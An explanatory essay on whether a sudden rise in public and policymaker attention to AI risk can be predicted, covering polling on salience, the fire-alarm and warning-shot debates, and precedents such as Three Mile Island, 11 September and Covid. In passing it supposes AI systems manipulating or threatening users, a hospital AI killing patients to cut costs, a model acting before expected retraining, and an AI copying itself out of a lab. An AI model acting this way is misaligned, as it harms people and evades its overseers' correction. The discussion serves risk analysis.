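# Forecasting an AI wake-up call: how public and policymaker attention to AI risk has shifted, and whether a sudden shift can be predicted

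## What would count as a wake-up call

In debates about artificial intelligence, a wake-up call is a sudden rise in public or political attention to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Many people who worry about AI expect one. They doubt that argument alone will move governments, but think a frightening accident or an undeniable advance might. Others think no such moment will come, or that it will change little if it does. The idea is also called a fire alarm, a warning shot or a risk awareness moment, and each name implies a different theory of how people come to take a danger seriously.

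Forecasting a wake-up call, or telling whether one has already happened, requires defining what it would look like in the data. In September 2026 a Gallup poll found that 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, while a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These results could both be accurate, because the two questions measure different things.

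### Four kinds of attention

Attention to a danger comes in at least four forms. Awareness is having heard of the danger. Prompted concern is the worry people report when a survey question names it. Salience is how readily the danger comes to mind as important without prompting. Action is what people do about it, from signing a petition to passing a law.

Suppose a local paper reports a crack in the dam above a town, and within a week nearly everyone has heard about it. When a pollster asks residents whether they worry about the dam failing, 70% say yes. When asked to name the town's biggest problem, the same residents talk about rents and schools, and only 2% mention the dam. The council votes money for repairs because its insurer insists. Awareness, prompted concern and action have all risen, but salience, the share of residents who name the dam unprompted, has hardly changed. If a dam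 in the next valley then bursts, the crack suddenly becomes the town's main topic of conversation, though nobody has learned anything new about it. The council may still do nothing if it has run out of money.

Prompted concern takes the least effort of the four to express. A respondent can say "yes, worried" about many issues in one interview, because worrying about one doesn't require worrying less about another. Salience is scarcer, so it is a better sign that an issue could compete successfully for a politician's time.

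### The most-important-problem question

Much of the measurement of salience in the United States relies on one Gallup question, which is also the title of a Gallup data release, *What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?* (2018). The release marks the question as open-ended, meaning that respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Gallup has asked it every month for decades, according to *Gallup poll most Americans don't consider inequality a pressing problem* (2019), a blog post from Exploring the Problem Space. The post also quotes a survey director at the University of Michigan, who says open questions are superior because they pick up what most concerns people "without any prompting".

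Gallup then sorts the answers into categories. WAMC's *What's America's Problem?* (2014) covered a poll in which 21% of respondents gave answers that fell under dissatisfaction with government, the largest category. This sorting can affect how concern about AI is counted. Someone who answers "robots taking our jobs" has named both a technology and unemployment, and a coder has to decide where to put that answer.

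An issue that 5% of Americans name unprompted as the country's top problem is already a big issue, though people new to these polls can easily misread such a small share as indifference. Even the most common answer can have a low share. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* reported that government led again in February 2026 with 29%. Money Talks News' *The Biggest Problems Facing America* (2022) listed the answers given by at least 5% of the 1,017 adults in a Gallup poll, and immigration made the list with exactly 5%.

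The share of people who name a given problem can also change quickly. In the early-2022 table from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 8% named inflation or the cost of living in January, 10% in February and 17% in both March and April. This doubling in two months is a useful example of a sudden shift in salience.

The question can't reliably detect small changes for an issue near the bottom of the table. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people. Assuming simple random sampling, the 95% margin of error around that figure is about 0.6 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% between one month and the next could still be chance, but a rise to 3% almost certainly isn't. Because answers compete with each other, a war or a price shock can also push an issue down the list without anyone worrying less about it. The rankings also reflect national mood. In 2025, Gallup asked a version of the question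 to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries, and Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported that only eight countries besides the United States put politics first.

### The fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people waiting for a clear signal about AI will wait until it is too late. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across roughly the full range of mental work.) He used a famous experiment to argue that a fire alarm's purpose is not, as most people would assume, to provide evidence of a fire.

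In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students who didn't know the smoke was staged sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. The other five groups stayed in the room even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, 10% reported it.

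If each member of a group of three had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, at least one member would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it in 38%. Some of the gap may come from people not looking around. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20.

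*Bystander Apathy* describes the two standard explanations for the rest of the gap. One is diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes that someone else will take on the burden of acting. The other is pluralistic ignorance, where each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, sees only calm faces, and concludes that all is well. Yudkowsky relies on pluralistic ignorance. Eight groups is a small sample, though he had read replications and thought the effect "blatant". Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. The podcast Skeptoid contrasts the smoke-filled room experiment with surveillance footage of public conflicts in three cities, where bystanders appeared much more helpful, and attributes the difference to the experiment's design.

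Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since he could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who sit through smoke get up for an alarm, which suggests to him that they had stayed because they feared embarrassment and had mistaken that fear for doubt about the fire.

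Yudkowsky says AGI will never have such an alarm, because every sign of it will be open to argument. His best reason is a selection effect. People are bad at guessing how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned more about how much intelligence chess requires than about progress in AI. A sceptic can make the same argument after each new feat, and will often be right. Yudkowsky also found that experts did not have thresholds ready. He once asked a panel of leading researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

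Yudkowsky's prediction has held up reasonably well on one point. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer for newcomers, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and making art. Machines have now done these things, and the explainer notes that none of them convinced people at large that AGI was imminent. That leaves open the question that matters for a wake-up call, which is whether people might become alarmed about AI without first agreeing that AGI is close. His essay offers much less on that question.

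### Grace's objections

Katja Grace says in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that she forcefully agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with its theory of fire alarms.

She begins with actual fire alarms, which often fail to get people out. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings too. The person alone jumps up to investigate, but the person surrounded by actors stays seated despite the alarm. (The psychologist who ran it told her that the participants were real but that he and his colleagues never wrote it up.) In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. All of them were in the restaurant, where by some accounts diners had wanted to finish their meals. She also collected a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms, but such a search finds only the failures, so it can't show how often alarms work.

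If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't create common knowledge that it is fine to leave. Grace thinks alarms mostly have more modest effects. They wake sleepers, give a cautious person a reason to cite besides her own fear, and, in schools and dormitories, put an authority behind the order to leave. Each of these effects comes in degrees, and none requires everyone to change their minds at once.

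She also considers climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and Covid, which all drew a great deal of caution, and she can identify no fire alarm for any of them. The bombing of Hiroshima does not clearly qualify as one for nuclear weapons either, since three days later Japan had not surrendered and the United States bombed Nagasaki. She thinks concern builds through accumulating evidence, talk, and a few people who risk embarrassment early and make it easier for the next few. She admits that she worked through the history quickly. A more serious worry is that her list consists of dangers that did end up getting attention. Risks that stayed in the condition Yudkowsky describes, with everyone sitting in the smoke, would be hard to think of because nobody raised the alarm.

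The two disagree most about pace. Yudkowsky expects public uncertainty to stay roughly where it is until very near the end, while Grace expects it to decline gradually. She doesn't claim that a gradual decline will be fast enough, and says in a footnote that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late. Yudkowsky rules out a sudden shift, and Grace is agnostic about one and thinks it matters less than people suppose, so a forecast of a wake-up call needs other support.

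Grace thinks people could build an alarm for AI. Real alarms are manufactured and come with rules. She suggests choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting respected bodies to agree on what each one means and what precautions should follow, and then publishing how close AI is to reaching them.

### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

"Warning shot" is the looser and more popular term, and its users disagree about whether anyone has to get hurt. The strictest definition is in *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. The entry uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, such as the publication of a persuasive book, but notes that writers sometimes use "warning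 shot" and "fire alarm" in this broader sense too.

By that standard, only a worldwide AI disaster could qualify. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, dropped the harm requirement and defined a warning shot by its effect on "a substantial fraction of the relevant human actors", such as governments and AI researchers. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows. From here on, "warning shot" means a harmful or nearly harmful event that raises concern about a worse one of the same kind. This definition sets no minimum level of harm and doesn't require new laws to follow.

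Oliver Guest's *"Risk Awareness Moments" (Rams)* (2023), written at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to define such moments by people's level of concern rather than by events. A risk awareness moment is the point at which the relevant audience is so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic steps against them become "possible, though not inevitable". A failing AI system could cause one, and so could a book. Concern might rise all at once or in several jumps. The relevant audience depends on the measure. An agreement between AI laboratories might need only their leaders to be convinced, whereas national regulation needs people in government and perhaps voters too.

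Guest cautions that such a moment might not lead to action. Officials who fully grasped the danger might be unable to act in time, or might decide that the benefits of AI were worth the risk. Two governments might each want a treaty but not trust the other to keep it. This seems right, and the concept's main advantage is that it separates concern from action. Its drawback is that nobody can observe that a drastic law has become "possible" until someone tries to pass it, so a risk awareness moment that led to nothing would look the same as no moment at all.

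### Gwern's circle

The essayist Gwern thinks the whole vocabulary is confused. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, he criticizes people who dismiss worries about deceptive AI as theoretical but promise to care once there is a warning shot. In his usage, a warning shot is harmless by definition, because people would call a damaging incident a shot or a disaster. (The EA Forum's definition instead requires a global catastrophe.) A harmless incident can always be read as either a narrow escape or a minor bug that engineers quickly patched, and calling it a warning shot already assumes the first reading. Gwern therefore calls the promise "viciously circular", since it amounts to promising to be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing.

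Gwern thinks early incidents will tend to become jokes, as happened with "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. A weak system that tries to manipulate someone looks inept, even endearing, like a small child announcing that he will kill you. Some people likewise dismiss the Cold War's near misses, taking them as proof that the system held, while others see proof of how close the world came to disaster. Gwern also points to industrial accidents, where investigators nearly always find a string of earlier faults that did no damage at the time and led everyone to relax. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that, in the current state of the media, rival camps can reframe an incident or drown it in noise before the public has taken it in.

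An obvious reply is to fix a number in advance. Whether it works depends on what the number measures.

A wake-up call could be defined by the event itself, such as a certain number of deaths, a certain dollar amount of damage, or an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory. Any outsider could then check whether it had happened, and the definition would avoid the circularity of depending on the response. But it would not measure whether anyone responded. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by Jeffrey Heninger, shows that harm and response are only loosely related. The harm from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 was too small to measure, yet no one began building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades afterwards (though regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many plants). In the late 1990s, opposition to genetically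 modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep and mad cow disease. Dolly hurt nobody, and neither had much to do with genetic engineering. The Covid pandemic, which may or may not have started in a laboratory, killed millions and led to no significant change of policy on risky virus research. Heninger warns that he checked some of these cases less thoroughly than others, but a rule that predicted the public's response from the death toll would get most of them wrong.

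The alternative is to define a wake-up call as a measured rise in the share of people paying attention to AI risk. Whether one occurred then no longer depends on how alarming the observer finds the incident. This answers Gwern, but it creates a risk of circular reasoning. Anyone who uses this definition can't also claim that warning shots cause wake-up calls if "warning shot" just means whichever incident came before the rise. The list of incidents has to be based on features that were visible on the day, such as deaths, money lost or the kind of system involved, and it has to include the incidents that everybody forgot. How often a rise follows an incident is then a factual question.

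Gwern's complaint about individuals still applies. Sceptics who won't name a threshold haven't committed to anything. Naming one doesn't stop them from explaining it away once it is met, but it does let other people see them do it. Grace's benchmarks could probably achieve no more than that.

### How high to set the bar

One forum post on AI safety calls a warning shot convincing only if "more than 50% of policy-makers want to stop AI development". This threshold is numerical but very strict, and it oddly measures support for a halt rather than concern about AI. A legislator who thought AI was the gravest danger of the century but wanted licences and inspections instead of a halt would count as unconvinced. The threshold is also hard to check, because policymakers rarely answer surveys in a way that would settle the figure. And a parliament can pass a law long before half its members would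 call the subject urgent, as long as the other half don't much object.

The EA Forum's "warning sign" is the loosest definition, covering any event that increases concern. One would occur almost every month, so there would be nothing to forecast. Kokotajlo's "substantial fraction" is a sensible middle ground, but he doesn't say how large the fraction must be.

Here, a wake-up call means a rise within weeks or months in the share of the public, or of policymakers, who treat AI risk as a priority. The rise must last long enough to affect decisions. Because this definition concerns salience, the natural evidence is what people say before anyone has mentioned AI and what policymakers choose to spend time on. A wake-up call can have any cause and need not lead to a law, but it must last long enough for someone to have written one.

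The definition excludes much that people might want to include. A rise from 60% to 75% in the share of Americans who tell a pollster they are worried about AI would not count, nor would two weeks of alarming headlines after which people go back to talking about prices. A slow climb from 1% to 10% on Gallup's question over five years would not count either. That last exclusion is uncomfortable because such a climb is close to what Grace expects and could well matter more than any sudden jump.

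## Theory and precedents: how disasters move attention, and when it fades

Four theories from political science bear on whether a frightening AI incident would produce a lasting rise in attention. They grew out of research on how public alarm rises and fades over older subjects such as smog, oil spills and nuclear reactors, where the record is now long enough to check the theories against.

### Why alarm fades

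In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) asked why Americans had suddenly started caring about pollution and how long their concern would last. Concern had grown much faster than pollution had. He argued that public attention to most domestic issues follows the same course, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

In the first stage, a problem is serious and a few experts are alarmed, but the public isn't paying attention. In the second, often after a dramatic event, the public discovers the problem and becomes both frightened and confident that it can fix it quickly. In the third, people realise what they would have to give up to fix it. Smog, for example, comes from cars, which millions of people like. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that threatens them and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its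 own second stage. The fifth is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Most of the agencies and programmes that politicians set up during the alarm survive into this stage.

People lose interest because they learn, in the third stage, how much a solution would require, though the problem may be as bad as ever. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that most people don't suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting to watch for long. AI has the first trait for now, and it has the second because many people use it and large companies depend on it. The third is doubtful, because new systems keep arriving and some of them are spectacular.

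Downs's theory predicts that an AI scare would be intense, produce a burst of promises, and start to fade once people saw that slowing AI down meant giving up useful tools or investment gains. But Downs also thought conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed, as with poverty and malnutrition in the United States. That assumption fits AI poorly because, if the risk is real, the worst would come later, possibly after the public had lost interest.

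Downs supported his theory with impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by coding 2,071 cases of the US federal government creating, replacing or abolishing an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s accounted for 67% of the organisational changes in environmental policy and 54% of those in energy. The peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

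They also found that activity did not fall back to its starting level. In five policy areas, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. That figure is rough because of the areas it covers. It leaves out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but was hardly busier afterwards, and includes education, even though education's busiest decade in their own table is the last one. Counting offices also doesn't show whether they did any good. Still, the general pattern supports Downs on the fifth stage. It suggests that a six-month AI scare could matter a great deal if it left behind an inspectorate with staff and a budget.

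### How attention becomes law

John Kingdon's 1984 book on agenda-setting is still the usual starting point for explaining why governments take up one problem and ignore another. Kingdon argued that three things develop separately: problems gain and lose attention, experts work on solutions, and politicians' motives change with elections and public mood. A policy window opens when all three line up.

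Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that the solution may have to exist before the problem gets attention. Attention often moves on before anyone can design a response, so most policy windows close unused. Advocates known as policy entrepreneurs spend years keeping a proposal alive while they wait for a window to open. Some are public campaigners and lobbyists, but Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that others are academics and analysts whom few voters have heard of.

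On this theory, legislators would respond to an AI disaster by passing some version of an existing proposal. A licensing bill with sponsors and agreed wording would have a chance, but an international halt that nobody had drafted probably would not, however well it fitted the danger.

Kingdon explains when a particular law passes. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, explain why policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in short ones. They call their theory punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. In ordinary times, a small group of officials, companies and specialists controls a subject and keeps it looking technical and dull. Complaints lead to small adjustments that relieve the pressure, which is negative feedback. Sometimes people come to see the subject differently. New committees, courts or agencies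 then take an interest, which attracts more coverage, and the coverage attracts more politicians. This positive feedback can break the group's control within a few years.

Studies of government budgets fit this account. Most spending lines change very little from year to year and a few change enormously, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. A quiet decade in AI politics is therefore weak evidence that the next year will be quiet. The account also suggests that if AI moved from technology committees to those that deal with defence, labour and crime, that might be a better sign of a coming shift than any single incident.

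Thomas Birkland studied disasters as "focusing events", which he defined as events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. That timing deprives industry and officials of their usual head start in explaining what happened.

He found that the amount of damage alone did not determine the policy response. Earthquakes had an established community of seismologists and engineers who proposed safer buildings after each one. Hurricanes did comparable damage but had few such advocates, and Congress mostly sent relief money. Oil spills had advocates on both sides, and Congress had argued about liability for them since the 1970s without resolving it. Then the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The pictures of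 dead seabirds were easy to understand and made the oil companies' position much harder to defend.

On Birkland's account, AI has one advantage over hurricanes: an organised community that wants action, although its members disagree about what action to take. AI incidents also often fail his timing condition, because the company that runs the system tends to find out first and publish its own account.

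### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In a July 1977 CBS News and New York Times poll, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that April approval was 46%. It was 34% after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. It had recovered to 57% by 2008, then fell to 43% after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Support for a technology can evidently stay low for longer after a scare than Downs's theory would suggest.

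These people were all answering a question that mentioned nuclear plants, but when Gallup asked Americans in 1979 to name the country's top problem, they mainly named inflation and energy. By that measure of salience, Three Mile Island was hardly a wake-up call for the public, yet it affected policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and rewrote many of its rules. Congress required emergency planning around plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body. But the House of Representatives voted down a six-month moratorium on new construction permits, the measure closest to what many AI campaigners now want.

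It is harder to say how much the accident contributed to the industry's later decline. In the theory of punctuated equilibrium, for which nuclear power was a central case, the change began around the end of the 1960s, when press coverage turned critical and the government's promoters of atomic energy began to lose control of the subject. Utilities had already ordered their last new reactors of the period by 1978, and a healthier industry might have recovered from the accident.

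Chernobyl killed people and spread fallout across Europe, but no major American nuclear law followed it. American utilities could correctly say that no commercial power plant in the United States used the Soviet reactor's design. Italy didn't use that design either, but its voters backed restrictions on nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed its reactors by 1990. Italians were more willing than Americans to treat the accident as evidence against reactors of other designs.

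### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Almost nobody named terrorism as the country's top problem in Gallup's poll just before the September 11 attacks. A month later, 46% did. The share had roughly halved by early 2002 and kept falling, with occasional revivals, such as a rise to 16% in December 2015 after the shootings in Paris and San Bernardino. In August 2026 it was under 1%. This pattern closely fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, including the brief returns of interest in its fifth stage.

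Many Americans still said they were worried about terrorism when pollsters asked, long after they had stopped bringing it up themselves. In 2000, 24% told Gallup they were worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. That rose to 58% on the day of the September 11 attacks, and for most of the next two decades it stayed between a third and a half.

Congress authorised military force within a week of the September 11 attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks. By the end of November a new agency was taking over airport security, and a year later Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. Much of this had been proposed before the attacks, as Kingdon would expect. The Justice Department had sought some of the surveillance powers for years, and a federal commission had proposed a homeland security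 agency early in 2001. The department and the airport checks remain, although hardly anyone now calls terrorism the country's main problem.

The same readiness could send a response in the wrong direction. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that after the September 11 attacks the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

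### Covid-19

Mentions of the coronavirus on Gallup's question rose from almost nothing at the start of 2020 to 13% in March and 45% in April. They were still around 20% in January 2022, then dropped to a few percent by that summer. Unlike most of Downs's examples, Covid directly harmed nearly everybody, through illness, lockdowns or closed schools. Attention lasted longer than after 11 September, but it ended with the emergency, and people did not then give comparable attention to the next pandemic.

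Governments spent trillions of dollars on the COVID-19 emergency, but preparation for later pandemics received much less support. The Biden administration's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for it, but negotiators dropped the money. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by 2025 it had hardly any staff left. Downs's claim that new institutions almost always persist looks weaker here than for airport security, perhaps because a preparedness office has few clients who would notice if it were gone.

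Some policy did follow the pandemic, however. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States. The same month, a US executive order restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or more lethal in order to study them. The order came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration that thought a laboratory had probably caused it. Whether this counts as a response to the warning depends on how late and how partisan one allows a response to be.

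### The case that a warning would fail

People who expect governments to ignore a warning about AI point mainly to Covid. In early 2021, Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He concluded in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that the practice run had failed.

Soares argues that gain-of-function research should be easier to stop than AI research. It employs few people, often depends on public money and has no large industry behind it. If governments couldn't agree to stop it after Covid, he says, they won't agree to stop AI research, which has enormous commercial forces behind it and poses a much more abstract danger. He has some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers were too junior in 2021 and will be better placed next time, but he doubts that advisers make that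 much difference.

Readers replied to the post with counterexamples. Governments acted strongly after 11 September, fixed the Y2K bug in their computers, paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and built a system to track asteroids. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence and wished more people had tried. Another said reformers normally expect a big law to take six to ten years, so two years of failure after Covid proved little.

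The best answer on Soares's side is that matching these examples would not be enough. He thinks making AI safe is harder than anything governments have managed before, so a government that handled AI as well as it handled the year 2000 problem would still fail. Much of the disagreement is about how much governments need to do. There are plenty of precedents for mandatory testing and incident reports, but there may be none for getting every major power to stop building more capable systems.

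The founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has a different objection. She calls the hope that a small disaster will rescue the movement a fantasy, and gives a hypothetical example. An AI system that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive care patients because it has decided that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some commentators are asking whether the patients should have been on life support at all.

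She thinks the event won't mean anything to people unless they already have a picture of the danger. She had one when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. She knew what linguists had said machines could not do, saw a machine do it, and within months had left her job to start the group. Hundreds of millions of people tried the same chatbot without reacting this way. Her experience supports her view, but it also shows that she means a lot of preparation.

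If Anyone Builds It adds a reason specific to AI. A system capable of destroying humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any survivable disaster would therefore involve a weaker system, and people could dispute its lesson. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping him make a pathogen, companies could say that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick, and ask to build better systems faster in the name of defence.

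The page also gives a reason to doubt that engineers could learn much from an AI accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable fault to particular wiring near a leaking coolant line, because its engineers understood every component. AI developers can't trace a model's unwanted behaviour to its source in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This is a strong point about engineering, but it's less clear how much it matters politically, because legislators have often restricted products before anyone fully understood how they did harm.

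### The case that attention could still grow

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that companies replace their AI models often and that the models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. A system might therefore overestimate its abilities and attempt something it can't finish, or act before it is ready because it expects its developers to retrain it soon. Either would produce the visible, survivable failure that older arguments had ruled out.

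The political half of the essay argues that a warning would reduce how much foresight governments need. Ministers rarely regulate a danger that has never materialised. After a failure, they only have to respond to something that has happened, and people who dislike speculative arguments can join in. The essay argues that the response could turn out well or badly, and concludes that planning it in advance is unusually valuable. Optimists and pessimists are closer on this than they sound, since the PauseAI founder and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also call for people to prepare now.

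Others think attention can grow without any disaster. Job losses could turn voters against AI, and open letters and published incidents could inform people who haven't been following the subject. Some of them argue that the usual precedents are the wrong ones. In their view, politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because spills didn't threaten their own lives, but if they came to believe that AI might kill them, they would treat it like the threat of war. Their preferred example is nuclear weapons, because governments understood what an atomic bomb would mean before anyone had detonated one.

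But governments that understood the atomic bomb early also raced to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union each professed to want disarmament but could not agree on terms. A warning about AI could easily convince governments that the technology is immensely powerful without making them want less of it.

### One scenario, condition by condition

A framework on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, lists eight conditions for an event to act as a wake-up call. The event has to be likely, and early enough to leave time for a response. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to cause a backlash against AI development. There must also be a workable way to respond, which here means acting against superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

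It is likely enough that attackers will use AI agents to shut off fuel or water across a large part of the United States for a week, and this could well happen early enough to be a useful warning. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. In 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and collected a $4.4 million ransom. Since then, AI agents have done most of the work in some real intrusions.

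The attack would probably be visceral if it interrupted ordinary life. The Colonial Pipeline hackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attacks were more technically impressive but drew little attention outside the security field. It is less certain that the attack would feel sudden. A single large one would, but people would have time to get used to a series of attacks that each got slightly worse.

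The scenario scores poorly on surprise, because experts and film-makers have predicted such attacks for years. I doubt that this condition deserves much weight.

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. Having recently seen a similar accident on screen seems to have made people more alarmed by the real one.

An attack by an AI agent would be easier to attribute than a pandemic, whose origin may stay in dispute for decades. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it changes code, and the company that runs the model may find the attack in its own records. But if a hostile government had ordered the attack, the public would blame that government before the software.

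A backlash against AI companies is the least likely step. The companies would answer that defenders need the same models the attackers used, as Anthropic did after finding that hackers had used its Claude models. That argument is more effective because it is partly true. The available policy responses also focus on cybersecurity. Within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, federal officials ordered pipeline companies to report intrusions, and in 2022 Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in general. Both measures addressed the victims' security rather than the attackers' tools. An AI version of the attack would most likely produce a wake-up call about cybersecurity, with AI as a secondary concern.

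### Where the precedents fit and where they don't

The pessimists are right that salience fades. After both 11 September and Covid, most of the fall came within about two years. They also have good evidence that responses tend to target the nearest culprit or adopt measures that somebody already wanted. The optimists can point to how fast Congress acted in 2001, and to Three Mile Island, which changed both regulation and opinion despite causing little physical harm.

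These three events can illustrate how a disaster moves attention. But they are famous partly because they had consequences, so they can't be used to estimate how often disasters have this effect.

The comparison with AI also fails in two ways. Reactors changed little between 1979 and 1980, so regulators had time to study the accident and write rules that still applied when they finished. An AI rule that took two years to write might cover systems that nobody used any more. Reactor accidents were also rare, whereas AI incidents could come every few weeks. Frequent incidents might keep renewing the public's attention, which would break Downs's cycle, or they might wear the public out, and the three precedents don't show which would happen.

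Another difference is whether other countries have to agree. The United States didn't need their agreement to lock cockpit doors after 11 September or retrain reactor operators after Three Mile Island, and it could also impose testing or licensing on its own AI companies without it. A halt to the most advanced AI would require rival governments to stop too, and each would have to believe that the others had. In this respect, Soares's comparison with virus research fits a halt better than the other two precedents do, but it is also the least encouraging of the three.

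## AI alarms from 2014 to 2025

Several alarms about AI since 2014 have had very different results. In 2015, warnings from famous scientists and technologists led to a research programme, but the White House then concluded that the danger should barely affect policy. In 2023, similar warnings led to an international summit within months. By early 2025, the British and American governments, which had responded most eagerly, had moved on to other topics.

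### *Superintelligence* and the letter of 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass human intelligence and, unless people had prepared for it, cause their extinction. The book is difficult to read, but it became a best-seller. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that his supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, which turned many Americans against pesticides, and that Bill Gates recommended it.

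Most people heard the warning about AI from two men who did not work on it, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. In October 2014, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI could be the biggest threat to humanity's existence (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level (*Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post from CSER, a Cambridge research centre). That December, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

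AI specialists took the prospect of advanced AI more seriously than its dangers. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs by the end of the century but found it very hard to say when. Yet many prominent researchers told reporters that Bostrom's fears were implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian noted that AI at the time could barely guide a robot through opening a door.

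In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit group. The institute excluded reporters so that people could speak freely. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for more research on making AI do what people want. Its strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". Such a mild request was easy to support, and the signatories eventually included not only Bostrom and Yudkowsky but also Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and later one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. The founders of DeepMind also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

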